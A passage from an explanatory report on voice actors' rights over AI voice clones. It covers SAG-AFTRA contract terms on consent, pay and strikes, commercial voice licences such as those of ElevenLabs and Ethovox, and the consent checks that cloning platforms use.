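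The contract separates replicas by where they come from. A producer makes an employment-based replica in connection with an actor's job on a particular film or series. Suppose Nora voices a ship's computer in a science-fiction film, and the producer clones her voice from those sessions. The clone is employment-based, and remains so even if the producer later wants to use it in another film. An independently created replica comes from outside the production. For example, Nora might own a clone of her voice and license it to a film she never worked on. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) confirms that the rules apply to voices as well as faces.

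SAG-AFTRA's guide for members, *Digital Replicas 101*, describes the consent rules for replicas. A producer who wants a performer to help make a replica must tell them at least 48 hours ahead, or at hiring if that is later. Whether or not the performer helped make the replica, using it for a performance they never gave requires their consent, based on a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". If the consent clause is in an employment contract, it must stand out from the rest of the text, and the performer must sign or initial it separately.

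Blanket consent was invalid. A producer who wanted to use an employment-based replica in a different film had to get the actor's consent before that use, and could not get it when first hiring the actor. The exception was a planned group of films, such as a trilogy, if the producer named each film, described the use and employed the actor on all of them. For a television series, the producer had to describe the use in each episode, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024). The "all uses" clause in Nora's 2019 cartoon contract would not have met these requirements.

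Many actors had already signed contracts with fine print that let a producer use their "simulated likeness and voice". SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) says such language is void where it conflicts with the union contract, but the union's *FAQs on AI* acknowledges that no arbitrator had ruled on the point.

The studio owns an employment-based replica, just as it owns the footage. The actor's control over the replica comes from the studio's promise to get the actor's consent before using it. This promise resembles the older rule on reusing film clips.

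An actor's consent normally remained valid after death. If an actor died without having agreed to a use, the producer had to ask the estate or whoever controlled the actor's rights. If the producer could not find that person, the union could consent on the actor's behalf. SAG-AFTRA said it would first make sure that the producer had tried every reasonable way to find them. It argued that without this arrangement, little would stop a producer who could not trace the heirs from using the replica. Consent was not required for satire, biography and other uses that the First Amendment protects, but this exception applied only to independently created replicas.

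Producers could still make ordinary repairs to a performance without the actor's consent. *Digital Replicas 101* lists noise reduction, changes to timing, pitch and tone, and "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". The last item is the most worrying for voice actors. It surely covers correcting a mispronounced name, but the guide does not say how many new words a producer can add before the adjustment becomes a new performance. Producers could also use a replica to dub an actor into another language without consent, because the older contracts already allowed dubbing.

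### Pay for days the actor does not work

When a producer uses an employment-based replica in the film it was made for, pay depends on the work it replaces. The producer must estimate, "objectively and in good faith", how many production days the actor would have needed. The actor then receives:

pay = estimated days × the higher of (the actor's daily rate, the union's daily minimum)

Suppose the film pays Nora $1,500 a day and the minimum is $1,250. The director adds several scenes for the ship's computer, and the producer generates her lines with the clone. If she would have needed three days to perform them in person, she receives 3 × $1,500 = $4,500. She also gets residuals, the payments actors receive when a film is shown again or moves to a new market, if the same work in person would have earned them.

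An actor gets no extra payment for a replica's work if the actor's existing salary already covers the equivalent days. *Digital Replicas 101* gives the example of an actor with a major role in a one-hour television episode. The actor works for three days, the replica does the equivalent of three more, and the original fee covers both. Highly paid actors on a flat fee for the whole picture also get no additional payment, nor does an actor whose replica appears in a scene that the actor also performed in person.

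Basing pay on days of work suits on-camera actors better than voice actors. A role that takes three days on set might take Nora an afternoon in a recording booth. An honest estimate for the extra scenes might therefore be one day, or $1,500, no matter how many lines the clone speaks.

If the producer reuses the clone in another film, Nora negotiates her own fee, which can't be less than the daily minimum. The 2023 contract set no minimum for an independently created replica, so a little-known actor could have licensed one for almost nothing.

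### What the 2023 contract left out

The 2023 contract did not stop studios from training AI systems on actors' performances, although many members had wanted a ban. In *FAQs on AI*, the union says that it could not win a ban in that round of bargaining and that the writers' and directors' unions had not won one either. The union kept the right to argue that training requires consent, but the contract does not mention that right. A studio could therefore have trained a general speech model on the soundtrack of Nora's film without breaking the replica rules, as long as it did not use the model to imitate her.

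The contract also lacked rules on storing replicas securely, although SAG-AFTRA had secured some in a separate agreement with Replica Studios, a voice company. Consent an actor had already given remained in force during a strike. If Nora had agreed in May to new scenes for the ship's computer, the producer could have generated them in July while she was on strike, provided they matched the description she had signed.

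It was less clear what would happen if the studio failed. *A.I. Digital Replicas* assures members that a buyer of the studio's assets would still need their consent, but *FAQs on AI* warns that bankruptcy law might create exceptions. After Lovo's collapse, the warning looks more reliable than the assurance.

### What changed in July 2026

On 2 May 2026, AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) announced a tentative agreement, this time reached without a strike. The new contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, a year longer than usual (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* puts turnout at 19.25%, so only about 18% of eligible members voted for the contract. In 2023, when turnout was 38.15%, about 30% voted in favor.

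The terms below come mainly from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Under the 2026 contract, a replica made without the actor's physical participation can still be employment-based. This matters for voices because cloning one never required a scan. The 2023 rules were written for scanning, in which technicians record an actor's face and body on camera, but a producer can also make a replica from the film's own material. *Digital Replicas 101* had described an independently created replica as one made without the actor's participation, which might have given a producer an excuse to put Nora's clone in that less protected category.

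The new rules also limit a producer's ability to rewrite a scene. Under the old rules, a producer could use a replica to alter a performance without further consent if the result stayed within what had been "scripted, performed and/or recorded". A producer could therefore have revised the script after Nora went home and argued that the new lines were scripted. Now a script counts only if she received it by the last day she performed the scene.

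Dubbing with a replica will require the actor's consent, but only in productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. An actor who licenses an independently created replica must now receive at least the daily minimum, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them.

The agreement also restricts what producers can do with fingerprints, palm prints and iris scans. The agents' summary does not list voiceprints or speaker embeddings, so a voice actor probably has to rely on the general rules for replicas. Those rules are now stricter about security. Producers must limit access to people with a legitimate business need and take commercially reasonable steps to prevent copying.

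During a strike, a producer can no longer use an actor's replica if that use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this change, the producer could have used Nora's clone to record new scenes in July.

A studio that sells a replica to another company remains responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer also accepts the replica rules in writing, including arbitration. This should work well while the studio is solvent, but may offer very little protection if the studio goes bankrupt.

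SAG-AFTRA won the right to be notified when a studio licenses performances for money to an unaffiliated company that will use them to train a commercial, public-facing generative AI system. The union can then ask for a confidential meeting, which may cover payment to actors. The studio does not have to notify the union if it trains its own system, licenses the recordings to an affiliate or gives them away. The notice requirement does not let the union block a deal, but the union would at least learn who is buying performances, which could help it ask for a share in 2030.

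### Synthetic performers and "significant additional value"

A studio could avoid paying to clone an actor's voice by inventing a voice that resembles nobody's. The 2023 contract required producers to notify the union and bargain before using such a synthetic performer, but it set no fee. The union sought one in the 2026 talks, nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Under that proposal, a producer would have paid what a human would have earned in the role into a fund.

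The studios refused because, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, they did not want to set terms for something they regarded as hypothetical. They agreed instead that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must compare the synthetic performer with a digital replica as well as with a live actor. If a producer argues that a stunt is too dangerous for a human, the union can reply that an actor's paid replica could do it just as safely.

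The contract does not define "significant additional value". A cheaper invented voice has value to the producer, though the union would presumably argue that savings do not improve the film. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator and seek more than the human performer's pay. Crabtree-Ireland expects negotiation and arbitration to take about a month, and he thinks the uncertainty itself will deter studios.

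A month's delay would be expensive for a film with a sound stage booked, but less of a threat to a voice role, because a producer can often record or generate the voice long after filming ends. The test also leaves the union dependent on arbitrators until the contract expires. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) points out that actors have no right to strike over AI until 2030, and the technology could change enormously by then.

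### Advertisements

The union's contracts for advertising are stricter in several ways. SAG-AFTRA agreed on them in April 2025 with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies. They run until 31 March 2028. Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues (2025) call it unusual to get an AI deal without a strike.

The SAG-AFTRA (2025) contract with advertisers for audio commercials defines a replica as a computer program made from a performer's voice that "can independently generate new voice performances". The definition depends on how the program was made, so a clone would count even if an advertiser adjusted it until nobody recognised the performer. A soundalike made without the performer's recordings would not meet it. But an advertiser that typed the performer's name into an AI system's prompt, or uploaded a recording of the performer, would need the performer's consent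 and would owe at least the minimum session fee.

An advertiser must describe the intended use and get the performer's signature. It can get consent in advance for future commercials if they are for the same product line and it starts producing them before its right to use the original commercial expires. That right lasts at most 24 months. A companion contract for television commercials, also from SAG-AFTRA (2025), gives the example of a performer who agrees to a replica that floats to show how light a yogurt is. The advertiser can later show her on a magic carpet without asking again, but it needs new consent to show her meditating on a mountain or to give her a different accent. Adding an echo to her voice would not require new consent. Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025), in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*, a summary by lawyers for the advertisers'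 side, stress that producers can keep using the digital tools they have always used.

An advertiser pays more in fees for a clone than for the performer. Suppose, for illustration, that the session fee is a round $400 and an audio advertisement runs for a year on websites and social media. The contract's fee for that use is $1,253.10, before annual raises.

- Nora records it herself: $400 + $1,253.10 = $1,653.10
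- Her clone replaces her: 1.5 × $400 + $1,253.10 = $1,853.10

The advertiser may still save on studio time, and it can produce the advertisement at any hour. But the extra half fee reduces the incentive to ask for a clone just because it is cheap.

The advertising contracts also require the advertiser to delete every copy of the clone when the permitted period ends, unless the performer agrees to an extension. The advertiser must certify the deletion in writing within 90 days, but the performer has no easy way to check the certificate. The advertiser can keep the finished commercials.

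Advertisers need the union's consent to train generative AI on performances under these contracts. Nora could not approve such training on her own, or veto it if the union agreed. An advertiser that properly transfers a commercial to another company is no longer responsible for whether that company follows the rule.

Advertisers may not use a synthetic performer mainly to save money. If a commercial combines one with a human actor, the advertiser must pay 1.5 session fees for the synthetic performer, plus contributions to the union's health and retirement plans. If every performer is synthetic, the two sides only have to negotiate over what contribution, "if any", is due. An advertiser might therefore pay less by using no human actors, unless the union can show that saving money was the main reason.

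### Cartoons and songs

Television animation has its own contract, whose AI terms fit voice work better than the film contract's. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) explains that a replica no longer has to resemble the actor's natural voice to be protected. The protection therefore covers a clone of the voice an actor uses for a squeaky mouse, even if it sounds nothing like the actor's own.

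Under the film contract, a producer who uses an actor's name to prompt an AI system for a synthetic performer needs consent only if the prompt also mentions a facial feature. The animation contract drops the facial-feature condition, which makes no sense for a voice, and requires consent whenever the prompt names an actor. Producers must also notify the union and bargain over any synthetic voice, including those of nonhuman characters such as a talking teapot or a dragon.

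If a producer digitally alters a performance into another language, the actor is eligible for residuals based on the foreign version's distribution. Residuals for a replica depend on what the producer paid to use it and on the time the actor would have spent performing. If a contract like this had covered Nora's detective series, the producer would have had to ask before cloning her voice for the new season, and she could have avoided the argument over "all uses".

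Singers have had a shorter set of rules since 2024, when SAG-AFTRA renewed its agreement with the major record labels for 2021 to 2026. A label must get the artist's clear consent, describe the intended use and agree on payment before it releases a recording with a replica of the artist's voice. The word "artist" covers only humans. Because these requirements apply to releases, they do not clearly stop a label from cloning a singer's voice for private experiments.

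### The video game strike

SAG-AFTRA's longest fight over AI was with video game companies. Game actors went on strike on 26 July 2024, mainly because the two sides could not agree on AI protections. The strike lasted 320 days. PocketGamer.biz's *SAG-AFTRA ends strike against video game companies after reaching tentative AI protections* (2025) reports that the union suspended it on 11 June 2025. The Beat records that 95.04% of voters approved the new contract on 9 July. The contract covers voice acting, motion capture and stunts, and its signatories include Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

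Games need a lot of dialogue, so pay under the contract is based on the number of lines. Performers receive a session fee for every 300 lines that a clone generates, with a line estimated at ten words, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech*. If a studio generated 1,200 lines with Nora's clone, she would earn four session fees, however quickly the software produced them. This measure is much better for voice actors than production days.

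Lines are hard to count when a character can hold an open-ended conversation. For such "real-time generation", the performer receives at least 7.5 times the minimum rate, according to the International Screenwriters' Association's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*. If the minimum rate is the fee for 300 lines, the performer is paid for the equivalent of 2,250 lines. The character could exceed that by speaking three lines to each of a thousand players, so an actor whose character might become popular has good reason to ask for more than 7.5 times the rate.

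The company must tell a performer about real-time use before the performer agrees to it. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the company must also disclose whether the replica will speak profanity or racial slurs, and it generally cannot ask for consent to future games when it first hires the actor. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. Actors can check that report against the game, but few will have time to count the lines.

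Davis+Gilbert notes that producers can build an independently created replica from existing recordings made outside the game agreement. Producers still need consent in most cases, but the rules are lighter than for a replica made mainly from union game work.

The table compares the four contracts with the most detailed replica terms.

| | Film and television, 2023 | Film and television, 2026 | Audio commercials, 2025 | Video games, 2025 |
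|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Specific description for each project | Same, plus dubbing in productions that start filming from July 2027 | Specific description; can include later commercials for the same product line | Specific description, including real-time use and offensive language |
| Pay for a replica's work | Estimated working days | Same, plus a minimum for independently created replicas | 1.5 session fees per commercial, plus use fees | One session fee per 300 lines; at least 7.5 times the minimum for real-time use |
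| During a strike | Earlier consent remains valid | Producer cannot use a replica where consent is necessary and the actor could refuse to work | Consent pauses | Performers can suspend consent for new material |
| Reporting | Notice to the union before using a synthetic performer | Same, plus notice of some training licences | Copy of the commercial on request | Usage report within 90 days of release |

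### When refusing costs the job

All of these contracts depend on the actor's consent, but many actors doubt that consent means much when a producer can hire someone else. In *A.I. Consent*, SAG-AFTRA says "the short answer is yes" to the question of whether a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica. It argues that producers could always do this and often did, with the demand hidden in fine print or raised only once the actor was on set, and that actors now learn about it in advance and can decide whether to take the job.

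A clear description of what her clone will do gives Nora better information, which is a real improvement, but it doesn't give her more bargaining power. She may dislike the planned use and sign anyway because she has rent to pay. Under the audio commercials contract, if an advertiser first asks for her consent on the day of the session and she refuses in good faith, the advertiser can dismiss her, though it must pay her for that day.

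Under the 2026 film contract, a producer must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan an actor, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. But the producer does not automatically have to disclose the reason, according to the agents' summary, so an actor who gets no explanation may not know whether the producer has a reason.

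The criticism is weaker for reuse. Under the film and game contracts, a producer generally has to wait until the actor has finished the first job before asking about a different project. If Nora then refuses to let her clone appear in the sequel, she loses the sequel's fee but keeps what she earned from the original. Advertisers can ask earlier about further commercials for the same product line, which leaves the performer with less leverage.

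Minimum pay helps for a similar reason. An actor desperate for work might agree to a free replica, but where a minimum applies, a producer covered by the contract cannot accept the offer. Minimum pay probably protects unknown actors better than consent does, because an unknown who refuses a replica is easy to replace, whereas a star can refuse and still get the part.

### Equity and collective refusal

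Actors have more leverage when they refuse scanning together, because a producer can replace one actor but not all of them. Equity, the British actors' union, tried to use this leverage in its negotiations with Pact, the trade body for independent film and television producers. In December 2025, Equity asked members working in film and television whether they would refuse to be scanned on set to secure AI protections. Turnout was about 75%, and 99% of those who voted said yes.

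This was an indicative ballot, which only tests opinion. British unions need a formal postal ballot before members can refuse work with legal protection, but the result gave Equity's negotiators evidence that a formal ballot could succeed.

If actors refused to be scanned, they would put more pressure on producers who want their faces and bodies than on those who want their voices, because a producer can clone a voice from dialogue the actor has already recorded for the programme. To withhold her voice, an actor would have to stop recording altogether, which is a much greater sacrifice than refusing a scan.

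### Child actors

Consent is a harder problem when the actor is a child. A boy who voices a cartoon character at eight will sound different at thirteen. Producers have traditionally recast such roles, but a clone could keep the eight-year-old's voice for as long as the series runs. A parent usually agrees to this on the boy's behalf, and he may feel differently about it at eighteen.

The union contracts address only part of this. The television commercials contract includes an example in which the advertiser must get consent from a child's parent or authorised representative and pay the child as a principal performer. The 2026 film contract forbids using a child's replica to depict nudity or simulated sexual activity. Deletion rules and consent for each project also limit how long a producer can rely on one parental signature. Requiring the performer's own consent at eighteen would be more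 direct and would resemble the NO FAKES Act's limit on licences for minors.

### Who is not covered

A union contract does not bind people or companies that never signed it. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold their recordings to anonymous buyers on Fiverr, so no union contract governed how the recordings were used. SAG-AFTRA says one reason it does not seek a complete ban on AI is that it has no power over companies it does not bargain with. A strict ban could send work to those companies.

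These contracts also do not cover much of the work that some union members do. SAG-AFTRA negotiates audiobooks separately, so none of the terms above would govern Nora's novels. The terms would not cover the non-union cartoon she made in 2019 either, or a corporate training video for a firm with no union agreement. According to the audio commercials contract, union rules forbid members to license their clones to non-union productions in any field that a SAG-AFTRA agreement covers.

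Performers covered by a union contract depend heavily on what the union negotiated, because laws such as California's section 927 defer to union agreements on replicas. These contracts protect actors whose voices are copied far better than actors who lose the chance to audition. A game studio that licenses one performer's clone for forty minor characters may follow every rule and pay for every line, but the other actors who might have played those characters receive nothing.

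## Licences that let a company sell a person's voice

The union contracts for films, advertisements and games mostly cover one producer and one production. A voice company instead keeps a clone in a catalogue and sells access to many customers, whom the actor may never meet. The actor's licence with the company therefore has to cover in advance anything those customers might do with the clone.

SAG-AFTRA agreed terms with three such companies in 2024. Replica Studios, an Australian company, sold voices to game developers. Narrativ let advertisers pay to use cloned voices in audio advertisements, and Ethovox planned a general speech model built from actors' recordings. Replica could not raise enough money or become profitable, and set 30 June 2025 as its last day of service, according to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down*. The Narrativ terms were due to expire in March 2025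 and the Ethovox terms that October. It is unclear whether the union renewed either agreement or whether the two companies still operate.

Investors have valued ElevenLabs at $11 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026). It runs a marketplace called the Voice Library, where people share clones of their own voices on the company's standard terms.

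### Recordings and training

A licence should name the recordings that the company may use. If Nora Feld's licence mentions only "recordings of the performer", the company could use her old audiobooks as well as the session it paid for. Under SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024), Ethovox needs written consent for any older recording, whatever its source, and must pay at least a one-hour session fee for it.

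A licence needs a separate clause on whether the recordings may train a general model, because an actor can have a clone deleted but may never get her speech out of a general model. Ethovox could use recordings only for a general model in which no individual voice remained recognisable. Narrativ could make a recognisable clone but not train a general model, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

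ElevenLabs takes broader rights. Its *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), which apply outside Europe, let it use people's voices to improve its services and develop new ones. This licence is perpetual, irrevocable and royalty-free, although ElevenLabs promises not to commercialise a voice "on a standalone basis" without permission. Users can opt out of training, but this does not affect anything the company has already done with their recordings. Nora should therefore opt out before she uploads anything.

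### Uses, languages and forbidden scripts

Narrativ's terms allowed only audio advertisements and required the actor's consent for each brand. An advertiser had to identify the product and supply the script. The actor could then accept, refuse or ask for more money. Under these terms, an advertiser would have needed Nora's consent to use her clone to sell diet pills.

Approving every script is practical for a thirty-second advertisement but not for a customer-service agent that generates its lines during a call. Replica's agreement avoided the problem by covering only "linear scripted content" in games, as GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members* reports. A licence that allows live conversation needs a list of forbidden subjects and a way to enforce it.

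ElevenLabs offers voice owners an optional filter, Live Moderation, that checks customers' text for prohibited categories. ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026) warns that the filter may miss some text. The filter also doesn't apply to customers who added the voice before its owner switched it on, so owners who want it to cover every customer need to switch it on before publishing.

Actors can easily overlook which languages a licence covers. According to ElevenLabs' guide *Voice Library*, customers can use any voice in any language the system supports. If Nora's licence covers "audiobooks" without naming a language, the company could sell Turkish audiobooks narrated by her clone without paying her extra, and she could not tell whether the clone was mispronouncing the text.

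### Exclusivity and duration

RadioToday's *Reelworld launches US AI voices for radio imaging* (2026) describes 60 AI voices for station announcements. Reelworld licenses each voice to only one station per market, with unlimited use, so local rivals can't license it too. Without exclusivity, two competing banks could advertise in the same voice.

An exclusivity clause in an actor's licence must state what it covers. If it gives the company exclusive rights in "the voice" without defining them, the company could argue that the actor may no longer narrate books in person. A safer clause limits exclusivity to the clone, one kind of work and a fixed period, and requires the company to pay extra for it.

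Replica's chief executive, Shreyas Nivas, told Fortune (2024) that the company licensed its characters for a limited time. Ethovox actors consented for as long as the company used the model, but the company had to keep paying them throughout. A single payment with no end date is the worst arrangement for an actor, because a company could still be selling her voice twenty years later without owing her anything. The NO FAKES Act's ten-year limit would rule out this arrangement for new recordings.

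### A flat fee or payment for each use

Suppose a company offers Nora a choice between $3,000 for a year's unlimited use of her clone and $0.20 for every 1,000 characters that customers generate. Voice123, a casting site for voice actors, lists $0.20 as the highest custom rate for ElevenLabs. A 100,000-word novel contains about 600,000 characters, so at that rate it would earn her about $120 (600 × $0.20). The last column adds a compromise, payment per use with a guaranteed minimum of $1,500.

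| Novels generated in the year | Flat fee | Payment per use | Payment per use, $1,500 guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3,000 | $600 | $1,500 |
| 25 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 100 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

With a flat fee, the company bears the risk that nobody wants the voice. But if the clone narrates 100 novels, Nora receives only $30 for each, and some of those may be jobs she would otherwise have done in person. Payment per use earns her more as the clone is used more, but leaves her with $600 if it attracts little interest. A narrator who needs the money now could sensibly take the flat fee, provided the licence is short enough for her to renegotiate.

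Ethovox combined the two methods. A four-hour session paid $563 for the first hour and $148 for each additional half hour, or $1,451 in total. The actors also shared at least 3.6% of the model's gross revenue in proportion to their recorded hours, as SAG-AFTRA (2024) explains:

actor's share = 3.6% × gross revenue × (actor's hours / all actors' hours)

If the model contained 1,000 hours of speech and earned $1 million, Nora would receive $144 for her four hours. Revenue would have to reach about $10 million before her share matched the session fee. The agreement also gave actors their percentage of the estimated value of anything other than money that Ethovox received in a deal, such as shares in another company. Without that clause, a company could trade the model for shares and report no revenue to divide.

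### What ElevenLabs pays

Nora cannot get the rate in the table because ElevenLabs no longer offers custom rates for newly shared voices. It now calculates a default rate from factors including the customer's plan and how long the owner commits to keeping the voice available. The addendum gives no figure for this rate, and ElevenLabs does not guarantee any estimate it shows an owner.

A voice's owner earns nothing when customers on the free plan use it. The owner can keep new free users from adding the voice, but ElevenLabs warns that this will probably reduce its use and visibility. For automated conversations, the owner can earn at most one cent a minute. At that rate, it would take about 938 hours of conversation to earn what Ethovox paid for the first hour of a session.

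ElevenLabs says that by about May 2026 the marketplace had paid out more than $22 million and over 10,400 people were earning from it. That averages roughly $2,100 each in total since joining. The typical figure is presumably lower, because a few people earn a full-time living from it. ElevenLabs has not published a median, which would be more useful to someone deciding whether to join.

Payment per use also depends on the company counting uses honestly. If the company in the example reported 60 novels instead of 100, Nora would lose $4,800 and might never find out. Ethovox had to send the union quarterly revenue reports and open its unredacted accounts within 90 days of a request. Late payments carried penalties that could double the sum owed. ElevenLabs shows owners how much customers use their voices, but its addendum gives them no right to inspect the underlying records.

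### Withdrawal and what remains afterwards

An actor who ends a licence will want the company to delete the clone, but a customer halfway through an audiobook still needs it. SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024) required Narrativ to delete every copy of the clone, and the recordings used to make it, when the actor ended the licence.

ElevenLabs lets each voice owner choose between immediate removal and a notice period of 30 days to two years, with a higher rate for a longer period. Suppose Nora picks two years and later hears her clone reading something she finds repugnant. She can remove the voice from the catalogue that day, but customers who have already used or saved it keep access for another two years. She cannot shorten the period once she has shared the voice. Anything customers generate before the period ends, including the reading she objected to,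 stays available indefinitely.

Customers have good reason to want protection against losing a voice. When Replica announced its closure, an animation forum user wrote in the thread *Replica Studios close down* that a project was only a quarter finished and could not be completed before the voices disappeared. ElevenLabs sells "Infinity voices", which are made from licensed recordings and which it promises to keep available. An actor who provides recordings for one should expect never to be able to withdraw the voice, and set the price accordingly.

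A fair compromise would let customers keep finished work but stop them from generating anything new after a short notice period. The licence must state both terms. Without the first, a publisher may have to withdraw audiobooks that it produced lawfully, and without the second, the company can claim that only its right to advertise the clone has ended.

A company may also sell its models. If Ethovox did, the actors' consent lapsed until the buyer accepted the same obligations in writing and SAG-AFTRA approved. Bankruptcy might weaken this protection, as it might the similar rule in the film contract.

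ElevenLabs excludes residents of Illinois from the Voice Library, and anyone who moves there must remove their voice. The company gives no reason in the addendum, but it is apparently avoiding the state's unusually strict law on biometric data, which lets people sue over voiceprints.

### Famous voices and their estates

ElevenLabs handles celebrities separately, in its Iconic Marketplace. A customer describes a project, and the celebrity or rights holder decides whether to approve it. The two sides then sign a private agreement on uses, territory and duration. ElevenLabs' catalogue, *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, lists no prices, so an outsider cannot tell what Michael Caine's voice costs or how much of the fee he receives.

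Most of the real people in the catalogue are dead, so their estates decide whether to license their voices. Several heirs may share the rights, so a customer should ask for proof that the person signing has authority to do so. Some estates may have few rights left to sell. California protects a person's voice for 70 years after death, and Thomas Edison, who is also in the catalogue, died in 1931. Someone who licenses his voice may be paying mainly for convenience and to avoid a dispute.

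The marketplace opened with 28 voices, including one of Mark Twain that ElevenLabs recreated from archival recordings, according to The Decoder. However, no recording of Twain is known to survive, so the voice must be largely guesswork. An estate that licenses his name cannot confirm that the voice sounds like him.

Licensing a fictional character's voice can involve the character's owner as well as the actor. In June 2026 the toy company Hasbro began licensing AI versions of characters such as Megatron and Mr. Potato Head (Axios, *Hasbro to license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head, other characters*, 2026). ElevenLabs built the voices from archive material and new studio recordings, some by the original actors. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the actors are paid and that the voices are for interactive products, not films or television. Hasbro reviews every deal, but neither company has said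 whether the actors can veto one.

Peter Cullen, who had voiced the robot Optimus Prime since 1984, was among the actors taking part. Hasbro published its tribute, *Remembering Peter Cullen* (2026), on 27 August, and Optimus Prime was still in the catalogue in late November. The public has not seen the contract that determines whether Cullen's family is paid for new lines or could withdraw his voice. Nora could spare her heirs this uncertainty by stating in her licence whether it ends when she dies.

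### Singers' voices

Kits AI converts one person's singing into another's voice. Its *Kits Creator Voice Library Payment Documentation* (2024) gives the singer whose voice is used $0.20 for each minute of audio that a customer downloads. A four-minute song therefore earns that singer 80 cents, however many people hear it. A singer who wants a share of a hit song's earnings also needs a royalty on the finished song.

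Record companies have begun to make larger deals. When Warner Music settled its dispute with the AI music service Suno in November 2025, the companies announced that artists would control whether and how new AI music used their voices, but they did not say what an artist would earn by agreeing. A right to refuse is valuable to a star, but a less successful singer would need to know the rate before deciding.

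### Actors who object and actors who profit

The Replica deal divided game actors when SAG-AFTRA announced it, Video Games Chronicle reported in *Video game actors speak out after union announces AI voice deal*. SAG-AFTRA said affected members had approved it. Many performers replied on social media that nobody had consulted them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, and the union then published the full terms. Many performers were also worried about the future of their industry, so better consultation would have answered only part of the complaint.

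ElevenLabs' own success stories give some support to that worry. Simon Patrick, who publishes his daughter's novels, found that an audiobook would cost more than $3,000 to produce. Authors can now make one with a marketplace voice for under $100, and much of the difference would otherwise have gone to narrators, studios and editors. But Patrick could not afford $3,000, so no narrator lost that job. He now earns a full-time living from his own clone. Jessica Anne Bogart, an animation actor, has earned more from the marketplace than from her previous five years of acting, and some customers later hired her for live sessions.

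ElevenLabs chose these examples to attract more voices, and they are clearly not typical. But they show that a licence can be a good deal for one actor while the catalogue lowers the price of everyone else's work.

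## Consent checks and removal rules on platforms

A licence does not stop a stranger from uploading 20 seconds of Nora Feld's audiobook to a cloning service. Only the company that runs the service can ask whether she agreed. If it doesn't ask, or its check fails, the next company that can act is the one hosting the finished clip, such as YouTube or Spotify. The NO FAKES Act would press hosts to remove unauthorised clones after a complaint, but for now both kinds of company mostly follow their own rules.

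### Ticked boxes and spoken consent

The simplest check is a box that the customer ticks to confirm they have the right to use the voice. The rule behind the box can be strict. ElevenLabs, for instance, forbids customers to "clone the voice of an identifiable individual without their consent", according to the policy archive ConductAtlas. A tick shows that the customer accepted the rule, which gives the company grounds to close the account later, but it doesn't show that Nora agreed, because nobody contacted her.

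OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have each required a consent statement spoken by the person whose voice is being cloned. If the statement's speaker embedding closely matches that of the reference recording, the same person probably made both. This is much better evidence than a ticked box, but it doesn't show which uses Nora thought she was agreeing to.

ElevenLabs uses a different test, Voice CAPTCHA. According to the company's *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), the user reads a newly generated script aloud, and software compares the live recording with the uploaded sample. Because the words change each time, the test is better than a fixed sentence at showing that the speaker is present. The script need not mention consent, because people who clone their own voices are assumed to agree to it.

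An earlier ElevenLabs safety page says that with this test, users of its high-fidelity cloning tool can clone only their own voices. Nora's publisher therefore couldn't make a high-fidelity clone of her voice from its own account, even with her permission. She would have to make the clone herself and share it. That is less convenient for the publisher but better for her, because the clone starts out in an account she controls. ElevenLabs's 2026 description doesn't say whether the test now applies to instant clones, which need far less audio.

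Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate" that would let a program clone a voice only after the speaker had agreed aloud. The company also published example code for developers to copy. The gate suits developers who want to act responsibly, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out.

### Lists of blocked voices

ElevenLabs also screens uploaded samples against its No Go Voices list, which covers officials, political candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people. The company says it updates the list in response to current events, user reports and new elections. Nora isn't famous enough to be on the list, and one long enough to include her would cause trouble for honest customers.

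Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. It compares each upload with all n voices on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it wrongly blocks an innocent customer is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

With 1,000 blocked voices, the chance of wrongly blocking someone who isn't on the list is about 1%. With 10,000 it is almost 10%, and with 100,000 it is 63%. ElevenLabs could require a closer match to block a voice, but then more clones of the people on the list would get through. These error rates are invented because the company has not published its own.

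A voice can also match the list even when its owner has consented to the cloning. A senator who wants to clone her own voice for a campaign would need an exception, and so might a private person who sounds like her.

### Checks on the customer

Other checks concern the customer rather than the speaker. A payment card or an identity document helps investigators find a customer after a fraud, and may deter some people from attempting one. Microsoft and Google have offered voice cloning only to customers they approve, so a business has to explain why it wants access. None of these checks shows that the speaker agreed. Nora's publisher, for example, would pass any identity check and could still use her clone to sell diet pills without her consent.

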